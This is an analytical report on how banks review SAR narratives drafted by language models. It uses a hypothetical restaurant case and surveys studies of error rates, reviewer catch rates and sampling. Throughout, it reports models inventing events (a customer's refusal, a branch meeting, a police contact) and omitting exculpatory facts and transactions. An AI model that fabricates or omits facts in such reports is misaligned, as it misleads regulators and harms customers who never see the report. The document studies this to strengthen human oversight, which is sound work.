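| $162,400 instead of $126,400 | Wrong amount | The agency, slightly | The draft and some arithmetic; the deposit records for the right total |
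| He refused to explain | Invented event | The customer | The branch note in the case file |
| His explanation is missing | Omitted innocent explanation | The customer | The branch note in the case file |
| The two wires are missing | Omitted transactions | The agency | The account's transactions in the case file |
| The activity is structuring | Wrong typology, and a claim stronger than the evidence | The customer and the agency | The branch note to raise a doubt; knowledge of restaurants and their insurance to resolve it |

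The wrong total is the only error that a reader can detect from the draft alone. Fourteen deposits, each below $10,000, can't add up to more than $140,000, but a reader who doesn't do the multiplication may miss this. The mistake is also the least important of the five, because the agency would overestimate the sum by $36,000 but would still be looking at the same man for the same reason.

The invented refusal is a much worse error. Under FinCEN's rules, a bank's duty to report a transaction depends partly on whether it knows of a reasonable explanation, and a customer who won't give one looks as if he has something to hide. The draft replaces the best evidence in his favour with evidence against him, and he will probably never see the report.

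Suppose the reviewer now checks every sentence against the file. The reviewer corrects the total from the deposit records and, while looking for the refusal, finds the branch note. The reviewer then deletes the refusal, adds the explanation, and doubts the word "structuring", since $9,000 deposits do not by themselves require a bank to file a report. Four of the five errors are gone. The narrative now describes a restaurant owner with a lot of cash and a sensible reason for depositing it in modest amounts, and the reviewer may well close the case.

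The wires sent $96,000, about three-quarters of the cash, to a company the owner had never dealt with, and his insurance doesn't explain them. They may be payments for kitchen equipment, or they may be the purpose of the whole scheme. The draft omitted the wires and accused him of something he had explained. Correcting the accusation without finding the omission could be the most harmful outcome of all, because it leaves the agency with no report and the bank with a possible failure to file, which Law360 notes is a factor in many enforcement actions.

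A reviewer who started with the list of transactions would have seen the wires in a minute or two. The reviewer could then ask the owner who the overseas company is, and perhaps ask someone who knows the trade about his insurer's usual terms. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the bank could report cash deposits followed by transfers abroad, include the owner's explanation for the deposits, and state that this explanation does not cover the wires. "Structuring" might still be the right word if the insurance story were false, but nothing in the file shows that it is.

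### How often drafts err

No published study appears to have checked machine-drafted SAR narratives against case files and counted the errors. Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 sources in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* and found that the evidence on agents that carry out investigations came mainly from three systems, including Co-Investigator AI. Gabani considers this too narrow a basis for general conclusions.

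The direct accounts describe kinds of error but don't give rates. When Naik and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 with raw case data, the models invented interactions, transactions and supporting notes in complex cases, even when explicitly told to add nothing. They write that this agrees with documented hallucination rates "frequently exceeding 20–30%", a figure they cite from *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, a general 2024 paper on the limits of language models. They did not measure that rate in their own drafts, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of SARs.

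The 70% completeness reported for the finished system's drafts is the investigators' average rating of 3.52 out of 5, expressed as a percentage. The figure needs careful reading because a draft missing three-tenths of its minor details might earn the same rating as one missing only the wires in the restaurant case.

Reiss reports that ChatGPT, drafting from Hummingbird's fictional cases, made up a meeting at a bank branch, although the data contained no branch information, and a contact with law enforcement that had never happened. The second error could lead a law enforcement agency reading the report to think that colleagues were already on the case.

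Reviewers would still need to check every detail even at 99% accuracy, as one of Reiss's engineers pointed out. If a narrative has 30 details, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 26% of narratives will contain at least one error. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources explicitly. Gemini's faulty answers contained an average of four hallucinations each. If errors in SAR drafts cluster in the same way, fewer drafts will contain errors than the calculation implies, and a reviewer who finds one error has good reason to look for more.

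The closest test in a bank comes from OCBC in Singapore. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, had three language models explain 20 alerts about money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. These texts were for the bank's analysts and not for filing. Evaluators who did not know which model had written which text scored them from 1 to 5:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
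|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 |

OCBC put GPT-OSS-120B into production for its accuracy and speed. Its texts were more accurate than Qwen's but left out more of the signals an analyst would expect to see. The most common errors in all three models' texts were exaggerated SHAP values, sometimes ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio between money coming in and money going out. Misreading this ratio is serious in a mule case, where the suspicion depends on money passing straight through the account.

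OCBC's design also makes some omissions inevitable. The classifier uses 280 features, but the language model receives only the ten that most affected the score, and its instructions forbid it to go beyond them. It must return red flags, reasons and references to the evidence, which leaves no obvious place for an innocent explanation. The bank had already confirmed all 20 customers in the test as mules, so the test can't show what the models would write about an innocent customer. In production, about 11% of the alerts that analysts reviewed did not lead to a confirmed mule.

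Retrieving evidence and checking the output seem to reduce factual errors. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tested this on synthetic alerts with unnamed models. The rate of wrong amounts, totals, thresholds or time order was 0.11 for a language model working alone, 0.06 when the system retrieved evidence for the model, and 0.03 in the full system, which also checked the output. The rate of references to nonexistent bank policies fell from 0.14 to 0.05 and then to 0.02. The share of sentences supported by the cited evidence was 0.54 for the model alone and 0.88 in the full system. None of these rates measures how often the model left out an explanation it should have included.

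*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on omissions, and it uses a current model. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. Starting from a few known transfers, the agent searched the records and listed the transfers it judged to belong to the case. On average, 81% of the transfers it listed were relevant, but it found only 60% of the relevant ones.

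Incomplete searching explains only some of the gap. The agent's searches returned 85% of the relevant transfers on average, and it kept 69% of those it had seen. In the BadgerDAO case, all 189 relevant transfers appeared in its search results, but it submitted only six transfers, and the only relevant one was the clue it had started with.

Some of the omissions were reasonable. In another case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. Elsewhere it dropped payments because it could not connect them to the original funds after those funds had mixed with other money, a caution a bank might want. Fu and colleagues ran each case only once, and the task was to trace funds, not to write about them. Still, a narrative based on such a list would have the same gaps, and a reader would find nothing wrong with its sentences.

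In cyber security, too, grounding a model in records reduced inventions without eliminating them. *DeepFaith* (2026) analysed 200 reports on multi-stage attacks. The rate of unsupported events was 21.4% for a plain language model, 15.8% when the model wrote out its reasoning, and 6.1% for a system that tied its claims to the evidence and verified them. The error categories also include wrong times and wrong attack stages, which resemble wrong dates and wrong typologies in a SAR. But attack logs differ from customer files, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often SAR drafts err.

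Newer models may respond better to instructions than the ones Hummingbird tried. JurisTech (2026), a company that sells software to lenders, gave several models finance tasks with missing information. The best models identified the gaps without inventing information to fill them, while the weakest used invented inputs in their calculations. With a prompt that JurisTech calls truthful, GPT-5.4 improved from "fair" to "very good" and Claude Opus 4.7 from "bad" to "fair", but GPT-5.5 fell from "very good" to "good". MiMo-V2.5-Pro was "very bad" with both prompts. This is a vendor's own test and did not involve SARs, but it suggests that a bank can't infer its drafts' error rate from the model's age or the prompt's wording.

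Some people in the industry are satisfied with the results. In an AML Intelligence article, O'Donoghue quotes Avalon Ingram, Asia-Pacific head of payments at the payment-messaging network SWIFT, as saying that regulators were applauding SARs written with language models as more accurate and richer in context. The quoted remarks contain no figures and are in some tension with AUSTRAC's warning. Regulators can judge whether a report is clear and detailed, but they can't know about the branch note or the two wires unless they ask for the supporting records.

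## How banks review a draft before it is filed

The two wires missing from the draft about the restaurant owner are in the bank's records, so someone at the bank could still find them before the report is filed. In a large bank, a draft may go through five checks. The investigator edits it, a second reader reviews the edited version, and a compliance officer or committee approves it. Quality assurance staff later recheck a sample of reports, and auditors or outside consultants test the whole process from time to time.

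FFIEC lets each bank decide how to review drafts, but a second review seems to be common. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), five trade associations listed "conducting a second review, obtaining necessary approvals" among the steps in preparing a report. They were arguing that FinCEN underestimates the work, so they had a reason to list many steps.

Banks seldom publish their own procedures. The table therefore combines official guidance, FinCEN's assumptions about time, and what software companies say about their products.

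| Check | What the reviewer has on screen | Time | What the bank records | What the reviewer is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator's edit | The draft and the case file, sometimes with links between them | No official figure for machine drafts | The final text and, in some systems, each change | Records that the software never retrieved |
| Second reader | The edited narrative, the form and the supporting documents | About 8 to 11 minutes for a standard report | An approval or a list of corrections | The same records, and omissions if time is short |
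| Sign-off | The findings and a recommendation | 20 minutes of staff time per case | The decision and usually a reason | Wrong details that the findings repeat |
| Quality assurance | A sample of finished reports and a checklist, ideally with the case files | No official figure | Errors found, often by analyst | Errors outside the sample or the checklist |
| Independent testing | Samples of reports, decisions and customer accounts | No official figure | Findings on the whole process | Rare errors |

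### The investigator and the second reader

The investigator usually sees more of the case than anyone who reads the narrative later. In DataRobot's workflow, the analyst can amend the draft before creating the file for submission, for example by elaborating on values that the predictive model highlighted. Such an edit would add detail about the restaurant owner's $9,000 deposits but still leave out his wires. DataRobot doesn't describe anyone else reviewing the draft between the analyst and the filing system.

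Co-Investigator AI, the system from Naik and colleagues, gives investigators a secure editing screen and records their changes. Such a log shows what an investigator corrected, but not whether the investigator checked an unchanged sentence against its record or skipped it.

Banks may not keep the original draft. They must retain a filing's supporting documentation, which the FFIEC defines as the records that helped the bank decide to file. A draft that the investigator read before the decision probably qualifies, but one that the software wrote afterwards may not. If a bank keeps only the final text, it can't work out how much its investigators changed.

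The second reader is often a supervisor. In BankersOnline's *Tips from the Regulators*, the authorities say it is especially important for management to review a report's contents adequately before the bank submits it. They suggest that a bank might do this in one central office, but warn against filing the report under that office's name and location. Doing so would introduce an error during the review and send investigators to the wrong branch.

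FinCEN's 2020 notice gives some idea of how long this reader has. FinCEN allows 40 minutes for writing and submitting a standard first report if the bank files in batches, and 60 minutes if staff enter reports one at a time. It assigns 19% of that time to direct supervisors, or about 8 to 11 minutes. Reports with extended content get 40 to 60 minutes of direct supervision, but FinCEN put only about 2% of first reports from banks and credit unions in that group.

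Those minutes must cover everything the supervisor does on the report, including any comparison with the records. For example, a reader who takes 15 seconds to trace each of 30 details needs seven and a half minutes. That leaves almost none of the shorter allowance for checking what the narrative omits. FinCEN also assumed that clerks would spend 32 to 48 minutes on the same report. Drafting software should remove much of that work, and a bank could give some of the saved time to the second reader, but it is not required to.

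These figures are assumptions. In an informal survey by the American Bankers Association, members said that FinCEN had left out quality controls, according to ABA Banking Journal (2020). The much higher figure of 21.41 hours per report doesn't measure review either. The banks surveyed by Bank Policy Institute (2024) added up the annual hours of everyone working on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality assurance, then divided the total by the number of reports filed. The total includes hours spent on cases that ended without a report. Banks with the same average could therefore differ widely in how carefully they check narratives against their records.

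### Sign-off by a compliance officer or committee

The person or committee that signs off on the draft decides whether the bank files it. FFIEC expects them to have the authority to make that decision, and expects a committee to have a clear way to settle disagreements. If a bank files repeatedly on the same account, its procedures should also involve senior management and legal staff. The board of directors learns that the bank has filed reports, but it may receive only a summary or a table, so it is not a further check on the narratives.

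FinCEN allows 20 minutes for deciding whether a case merits a first report. It assigns about 12 of these to direct supervisors, 2 to more senior managers and 6 to clerks, who assemble the files for the committee and write up its meetings. If three people equally shared the 14 minutes assigned to supervisors and managers, each would have less than five minutes per case. That is enough time to consider whether the narrative makes sense, but not to find a wrong digit in an account number.

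When software drafts the narrative before the committee decides whether to file, the draft is a convenient summary to give busy members. In the restaurant case, members would read in the draft that the owner had refused to explain his cash, and would probably take this as a good reason to file. A member who knew the restaurant trade might still question the word "structuring", but would have no reason to ask about wires that the draft doesn't mention.

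A bank need not document why it decided not to file, so its record of that decision may be brief. *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (NYU, 2025) reproduces a passage from the October 2025 answers in which the agencies add that FinCEN had previously encouraged this documentation without requiring it. If a bank does document its reasons, the detail can vary with the activity and need not go beyond what the bank's own policies require. A later reviewer may therefore find a full narrative for a case that the committee approved and a single sentence for one that it dropped.

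### Checks of form and checks of truth

Published guidance includes checks of form and checks of truth, often side by side. A check of form confirms that a report has all its parts, such as a date, a suspect and a reason for suspicion, and a reviewer can do it without opening the case file. A check of truth compares the report with the bank's records or with what somebody knows about the customer. The table applies six checks to the restaurant draft.

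| Check | Kind | Result for the restaurant draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critical field on the form is blank | Form | Passes once staff fill in each field or tick "unknown" |
| The narrative answers who, what, when, where and why | Form | Fails, but only because it lacks the customer's name and a branch |
| The form and the narrative agree | Form | Passes if the software put $162,400 in both |
| Each statement in the narrative has a record behind it | Truth | Exposes the wrong total and the invented refusal |
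| The account's records contain nothing important that the narrative omits | Truth | Exposes the missing wires |
| Somebody who knows the customer can explain the activity | Truth | May settle whether the insurance story is plausible |

FinCEN's electronic filing system automatically checks for blank fields, as the FFIEC explains. In *Quality Control Process for BSA* (2017), a discussion among compliance staff on BankersOnline's website, one contributor recommends a checklist of the report's requirements, with instructions for each line, and tells reviewers to check that the form's fields match the narrative.

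The advice to compare the form with the narrative made sense when an employee completed both by hand, because a mistake in one would often show up as a mismatch with the other. If software produces both from the same data, they can agree and both be wrong. The comparison still works when the two are produced separately, for example if the form takes its total directly from the deposit records and a language model writes the total in the narrative.

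A reviewer who checked only form would return the restaurant draft and ask for a name and a branch. After the investigator added them, the draft would score better on the checklist, but the report sent to FinCEN would still contain the invented refusal. Machine drafts are likely to do well on form because a designer can put every checklist item into the model's instructions.

Checks of form are useful because an investigator at the authority needs answers to the five questions, and Law360 lists failure to document those answers among the faults that regulators find in reports. But the same list includes failure to name all related or connected parties. A reviewer can find that fault only by knowing who the parties were, because a narrative that names one of three suspects would still pass a check that "who?" has been answered.

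The FFIEC tells examiners to assess whether reports "contain accurate information" and whether narratives are complete and explain clearly why the activity is suspicious. A reviewer can partly judge completeness from the draft alone, but has to check its accuracy against the records. A bank that uses these points as a checklist should therefore specify which records the reviewer must open. Otherwise, a reviewer may tick "accurate" because the narrative reads well.

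### What a second reader adds

In a hypothetical example, a set of drafts contains 100 errors and each of two readers has a catch rate of 60%. The investigator reads first and catches 60 errors, leaving 40. If the second reader catches 60% of those, or 24, then 16 remain.

This result depends on the readers being independent, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as one the first caught. Two people who work from the same case file are unlikely to be independent. If the software's search missed the teller's branch note, neither of them can see that the draft contradicts it. Similarly, if the software misreads a reversed deposit as a new one when it first converts the bank's records, the draft and the case summary will both contain the error, and an automated comparison with the converted data won't catch it.

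Now suppose that 30 of the 100 errors are invisible to both readers, and that each reader still catches 60 overall. That is 60 of the 70 visible errors, or about 86%. The investigator leaves 10 visible errors, and the second reader catches all but one or two. With the 30 invisible errors, about 31 survive, nearly twice as many as if the two readers missed errors independently.

| Readers, each catching 60% | Errors surviving if readers are independent | Errors surviving if 30 are invisible to all |
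|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 16 | 31 |
| Three | 6 | 30 |

In general, if no reader can detect a share *h* of errors and each of *k* readers catches a share *c* of all errors, the share that survives is *h* + (1 − *h*)[1 − *c*/(1 − *h*)]^*k*. Adding readers reduces only the second term. In this example, a third reader removes about one more error, whereas a bank that measured one reader's catch rate and assumed that readers miss errors independently would expect about ten.

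One extra reader with different records can catch more errors than several with the same ones. Suppose the second reader in the example searched the bank's systems afresh, and this made half of the 30 hidden errors visible. If this reader still caught 86% of the visible errors, about 19 errors would remain. With only the original file, at least 30 would remain no matter how many readers were added.

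Dividing errors sharply into visible and invisible is a simplification. Many errors are merely hard to see, such as a claim that deposits are "unusually large for a business of this type", and a second reader sometimes notices one that the first missed. This would put the result between 16 and 31. The calculation also assumes that the second reader is as careful as the first. A supervisor who has eight minutes and knows that the investigator has already approved the text may be less careful, and more errors would then survive.

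### Quality assurance and what a sample can reveal

A contributor to *Quality Control Process for BSA* describes a bank where reviewers check all cases and reports, mainly to confirm that staff have properly documented the decision to file or not. For other work, the bank checks a sample and can add another 5% for each analyst whose documentation or decisions contain errors. This is one practitioner's account, from before banks used language models.

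Checking an extra 5% of an analyst's reports makes sense if the analyst caused the errors. When software drafts reports for everyone, an error in one analyst's report may come from a software fault that affects every analyst's reports. In that case, extra checks on that analyst's work would find some more examples, but the bank would learn more by reviewing reports with the same typology or from the same software version, whoever approved them.

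A sample can also miss every error by chance. In another illustration, a bank files 10,000 reports a year, and 3% of the narratives, or 300, contain a material error. Quality assurance picks 50 at random. Each has a 97% chance of being free of material errors, so the chance that all 50 are is 0.97 to the 50th power, or about 22%.

Reviewers may also miss errors in the reports they check. If they recognise only half of the wrong narratives, each report in the sample has a 1.5% chance of producing a finding, and the chance of no findings rises to about 47%, even though 300 of the bank's reports are materially wrong.

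| Filed narratives that are wrong | Chance of no findings in 50 if reviewers recognise every error | Chance of no findings in 50 if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 78% |
| 3% | 22% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |

A sample of 50 is therefore reasonably good at detecting a serious breakdown but poor at detecting a moderate problem. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 3% of narratives are wrong, the bank would need to sample 99 reports if reviewers recognise every error, or 199 if they recognise half. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 50, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 6%, or below about 12% if they recognise half the errors.

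These calculations assume that reviewers draw reports at random and that errors are scattered among them. But software can get one kind of case wrong every time. If a fault affected every report on elder exploitation, and these made up 2% of filings, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 36% of the time. A bank could guard against this by sampling every typology, including the rare ones. Once a reviewer noticed the fault, staff could find the other affected reports much more easily than 200 unrelated errors.

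The number of errors quality assurance staff find depends largely on which documents they have. A finished report and a checklist let them confirm that the restaurant narrative includes a suspect, dates, an amount and a reason, but they need the case file to find the invented refusal. The bank has usually filed the report with the authority before they read it, so a correction means amending a report that investigators may already have used.

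### Independent testing

In independent testing, people who don't run the process, such as the bank's internal auditors or outside consultants, examine it as a whole. Their methods vary, but the steps that FFIEC gives government examiners are a useful guide to a thorough test. FFIEC first suggests that an examiner map the bank's process and follow an alert all the way through it. This could show, for instance, that a branch's notes never reach the case file.

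Under the steps, examiners are to sample filed reports from FinCEN's database or the bank's own records and assess them for accuracy and completeness. They are also to sample the bank's decisions and determine whether each choice to file or not was reasonable, supported and timely. The sample of decisions can include cases the bank wrongly dropped, which don't appear among filed reports.

Other steps start with customers instead of reports. The examiner selects accounts and obtains their opening documents, two to three months of statements showing every transaction, sample items such as cheques and wire records, and sometimes loan files and correspondence. The examiner looks for unusual activity in these records, then checks whether the bank's monitoring detected it. Next, the examiner discusses the transactions with management, finds out whether the account officer knows the customer, and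 determines whether the transactions have a reasonable explanation.

This is the check most likely to find the restaurant owner's wires, because the examiner would see $96,000 leaving the account before reading any narrative about the deposits. The conversation with the account officer might also bring out the owner's explanation for his cash, even if the software never retrieved the branch note. But the check is slow, and an examiner can do it for only a few customers.

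The FFIEC also tells examiners to choose the size and content of their samples based on risk, including weaknesses in monitoring, earlier findings, recent mergers and the quality of the bank's own audits. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the error rate in such a sample is not an estimate of the bank's overall error rate, because examiners look where errors seem likely.

Government examination can also depend partly on auditors' testing. The examination procedures of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, let examiners adjust their scrutiny according to how far they can rely on a bank's independent testing (OCC, 2025). If the auditors confirmed only that narratives were complete and matched their forms, an examiner who relied on that work would look less closely at reports that nobody had checked against the records.

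## What has been measured among anti-money-laundering staff

No published study appears to have measured what share of the errors in machine-drafted SAR narratives investigators catch. The most direct test would be to put known mistakes into drafts, give the drafts to investigators, and count how many mistakes they corrected. Researchers have instead asked investigators what they think of drafts, timed compliance staff on other tasks, collected analysts' comments on machine-written explanations, and polled experts on how they judge risk.

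Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 and found little evidence on how anti-money-laundering analysts use AI tools in practice. Technical papers mostly measured model performance, and theories about how analysts gain or lose trust in these tools had not been tested in working banks. According to one of the review's case studies, analysts at Commonwealth Bank of Australia did not escalate anomalies because they assumed the system was reliable. This explanation is second-hand, and it includes no figure for how often the analysts checked the system's output.

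### Six investigators' opinions of drafts

The only ratings of drafted SAR narratives by working investigators come from the test of Co-Investigator AI, the multi-agent drafting system. The six investigators, all with several years' experience, rated its drafts independently. They gave the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, meaning the time a draft could save. Naik and colleagues also converted the efficiency rating to a percentage, and conclude that the drafts save investigators around 61% of their time.

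The 61% time saving is a rescaled opinion rating. Naik and colleagues don't report how long investigators took to write narratives, with or without a draft. The conversion is also arbitrary. Because the scale starts at 1, a draft that every investigator gave the lowest rating would still count as saving 20% of the time. If the lowest rating counted as 0% and the highest as 100%, the same 3.06 would become about 52%, though that wouldn't measure time either. A rating of 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is a lukewarm opinion of how much the drafts help.

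The same conversion produces an even less plausible claim about the part of the system that looks for activity in unlikely places. Investigators rated it 5 out of 5 on average, which Naik and colleagues present as 100% and describe as "perfect accuracy". Measuring its accuracy would require a set of cases in which the anomalous locations were already known. The rating shows only that the investigators were very satisfied with what they saw.

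The completeness rating of 3.52 is also hard to interpret because the investigators did not rate narratives written by their colleagues on the same scale, so it can't be compared with a bank's usual work. Naik and colleagues don't report the number of drafts, how much the six investigators disagreed, or whether the investigators compared each draft with the full case file.

### An experiment with 52 staff at a Georgian bank

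In *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's dissertation at the Polytechnic Institute of Bragança in Portugal, Bagashvili (2025) timed 52 of the roughly 60 anti-money-laundering staff at a bank in Georgia as they did four compliance tasks with and without a language model. The tasks were to summarise a contract in Slovak, write a short company profile in English from a Russian document, search for bad news about a company, and check the background of somebody who wanted to open an account. None of the tasks involved reviewing a drafted narrative.

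The dissertation describes its design in two incompatible ways. The abstract describes five tasks and two groups, one with the language model and one without. The methods chapter and appendix describe four tasks and a crossover in which half the staff used the model for the contract and the news search and did the other two tasks by hand, while the other half did the reverse.

The analysis is consistent with a crossover design. Bagashvili used paired tests, which compare each person's results under the two conditions and so would make no sense for separate groups. The dissertation also has 104 pairs of results, which matches 52 people doing two tasks under each condition. Bagashvili probably wrote the abstract for an earlier plan, because it still contains a prediction that the group with AI will do better instead of the actual result.

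| Average per task | With the language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13.8 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| Corrections | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.23 | 3.20 |

Each pair compares two different tasks, such as the Slovak contract with the model and the Russian document by hand. This matters little for the averages, because the other half of the staff had the opposite arrangement, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out. A bigger problem is that the test treats the 104 pairs as independent, although each person supplied two. The time saving is so large that it would remain statistically significant after any correction for this, but the gain in accuracy might not. Its reported p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model made no difference, is 0.012. In the worst case, where a person's second pair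 added no new information, the p-value would be about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The model roughly halved the time the tasks took, but some of that saving probably came from translation, since two of the four tasks used documents in Slovak or Russian. The averages combine all four tasks, so they don't show how much time the model saved on documents in a language the staff read easily. Most SAR drafting in an American or Australian bank would involve records in English.

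The accuracy score covers correct identifications and the completeness of the summary. It measures the combined work of the person and the model, not the catch rate, which is the share of the model's errors that staff corrected. If the model's output was 84% right and staff changed nothing, the final score would be 84% and the catch rate would be zero. If the output was 68% right and staff corrected half of the errors, the final score would also be 84%, but the catch rate would be 50%. Telling these cases apart would require a score for the model's unedited output, which the dissertation doesn't report.

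The fall in corrections is also ambiguous, because Bagashvili defines corrections in two ways. In the methods chapter, they are corrections that a task required after review, so fewer would mean better work. In the results chapter, they are changes that participants made to their own work before submitting it, so fewer could mean that the model made fewer mistakes or that participants checked less carefully. Bagashvili takes the fall as a sign of better work and less mental effort, partly because staff spent less time rechecking documents. Less rechecking by reviewers of SAR drafts would be concerning unless the drafts had also become more accurate.

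Among tasks done with the model, those that took longer tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.44. For tasks done by hand, the correlation was 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. People who spent longer with the model may have used the extra time to check its output and find mistakes. But these figures mix different tasks, and a similar correlation would appear if the slower tasks were the ones the model did best. Comparing fast and slow staff on the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

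Participants mostly liked the tool, although one said that AI sometimes loses context and takes extra effort to correct. Age and years of experience did not significantly predict accuracy, time or corrections when participants used the model. Bagashvili concludes that AI benefits junior and senior staff alike. The result doesn't show that a junior reviewer would catch as many errors in a SAR draft as a senior one, since an experienced investigator's main advantage may be knowing which part of a plausible narrative to doubt.

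### How much of the saving comes from not checking

A measured time saving can be misleading if reviewers achieve it by skipping checks. In a hypothetical case, an investigator needs 90 minutes to write a narrative by hand, but only 10 minutes to read a machine draft and 15 to correct it. The draft makes 25 factual claims, and verifying each against the case file takes 2 minutes. Checking them all adds 50 minutes, which reduces the saving from 65 minutes to 15.

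| Claims verified | Reading and correcting | Verifying | Total | Saved compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 55 minutes |
| None | 25 minutes | 0 minutes | 25 minutes | 65 minutes |

An investigator who verifies five of the 25 claims saves 55 minutes, but 40 of those minutes come from leaving the other 20 claims unchecked. If the investigator picks the five at random and would recognise any error among them, the catch rate for wrong claims is 20%. Skipping checks would probably save even more time than this, because the table assumes 15 minutes of corrections in every case, and an investigator who finds fewer errors has fewer to correct.

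A saving of 55 minutes out of 90 is 61%, the same as the figure for Co-Investigator AI. The match is a coincidence, but it means that even if investigators had timed themselves and found a 61% saving, they could have done very little checking. In this example, the cut of more than 80% that Amalgamated Bank expects would leave less than 18 minutes in total, or under 8 minutes for corrections and checks after one reading. The bank's narratives and software may be quite different, but it is unclear how much checking the remaining time would allow.

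The time saved depends heavily on the figure of 2 minutes per claim. If the software links every sentence to its record and the investigator needs only 15 seconds to confirm each one, checking all 25 takes about 6 minutes and saves 59. At 2.6 minutes per claim, full checking takes as long as writing by hand, and above that it takes longer. None of the studies of anti-money-laundering staff measured how long it takes to verify a claim, so nobody can tell from published evidence which case is typical.

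The table also leaves out the time spent checking the draft for omissions. If that means another 20 minutes reading the account's transactions, the 15-minute saving becomes a 5-minute loss. Someone writing the narrative by hand would normally have read those transactions already while deciding what to say.

The row for full checking fits the early experience of Naik and colleagues with single prompts, when checking the drafts used up the time saved in writing. In the invented case, the saving would disappear if corrections took 30 minutes instead of 15. Naik and colleagues give no minutes for this finding either, but they drew it from work in which people did the validation. The later 61% is an opinion about how much time a draft might save. The finding and the estimate are compatible if the finished system writes much better drafts, or if the investigators who rated it weren't counting the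 time for a full check.

### Analysts who read machine-written explanations

At OCBC in Singapore, three full-time analysts spent a month reviewing alerts that came with machine-written explanations of why a customer might be a money mule. They confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. However, Zhang and colleagues also write that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, or 400 in total, which is not entirely consistent with 302 alerts a month.

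These results come from real use by bank staff, and an improvement of this size is probably not due to chance. But they provide little evidence about the effect of the explanations, because OCBC replaced the rules with a new classifier at the same time. A better classifier would raise the share of confirmed alerts even if the analysts never read the explanations.

The 89% also depends on the judgement of the analysts being studied, who confirmed cases after reading an explanation of why the customer looked like a mule. If the explanation persuaded them to confirm a doubtful case, the figure would go up. Police seizure orders would provide a more independent check. The bank used them along with analysts' decisions to label its training data, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate result for them in the live month. Confirmed cases are also used to retrain the classifier, so a wrong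 confirmation could lead it to flag similar customers, with explanations that look just as convincing.

The analysts were positive about the text, which they said helped them judge whether a prediction was plausible before they began a full investigation. They had found the earlier charts of SHAP values slow to interpret. The text also drew their attention to non-financial warning signs that they did not usually monitor. It apparently changed some of their decisions. When an alert involved little money, they could put the customer under short-term monitoring instead of dismissing the alert.

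Zhang and colleagues did not time the analysts or test whether the text made their decisions more accurate. People can find such text helpful without deciding better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a randomised experiment outside banking, analysis written by a language model did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations a bank intends only as an aid may still influence analysts.

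Interviews with fraud analysts suggest how careful checking might decline. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), analysts who had reviewed transactions with machine-generated explanations said they tried to be as fast and precise as possible. One read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, but expected to get faster as trust in them grew. This is only one person's prediction, and it comes from fraud work, but speeding up is a sensible response to a tool that is usually right. In the invented case above, the same investigator might verify all 25 claims in the first month and only five in the sixth, and the bank would record a growing time saving.

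The analysts also wanted explanations that they could easily verify against other parts of the data. Such explanations would reduce the effort of continuing to check, instead of relying on people to stay suspicious.

Some banks may not expect analysts to judge the software's output. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes a bank where transaction-monitoring analysts were generally not concerned with the quality of the model's output, which was the job of quality assurance staff. This arrangement is reasonable for a classifier, because its error rate becomes clear only over many cases. It works less well for a drafted narrative, because the analyst with the case file open is best placed to notice a false statement, such as a claim that the customer refused to explain his cash.

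### Pressure to follow the framework and to file

Reviewers' habits of judgement matter even before software writes anything. A survey published in 2024 polled 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk, through 23 professional groups on LinkedIn. Nine of them were later interviewed. Participants came from 109 countries, and nearly half were from commercial banks. The survey had five single-question polls, and people could answer as many as they liked, so each poll received between 250 and 576 answers.

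Respondents relied heavily on rules and known patterns. Of 490 people, 72% said recognising indicators of money laundering was the most useful basis for suspecting a customer. Of 344 people, 54% said their organisation's policy had the most influence on the quality of a risk decision. Experience did not seem to make people more independent of their employers. When asked how they could tell a risk assessment was sound, those with up to ten years in the field most often chose compliance with regulation, while those with more than ten years most often chose compliance with internal policy.

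The evidence on fear comes from the nine interviews, since none of the polls covered it. One interviewee described feeling pressed to tick the box when the evidence was insufficient. Another would report a transaction that still seemed doubtful, even if nothing linked it directly to money laundering, because reporting was safer with the regulator. Some said they reported unusual transactions even when the customer had given satisfactory evidence. A reviewer who thought this way might find the branch note about the restaurant owner's insurance, believe it, and file the report anyway.
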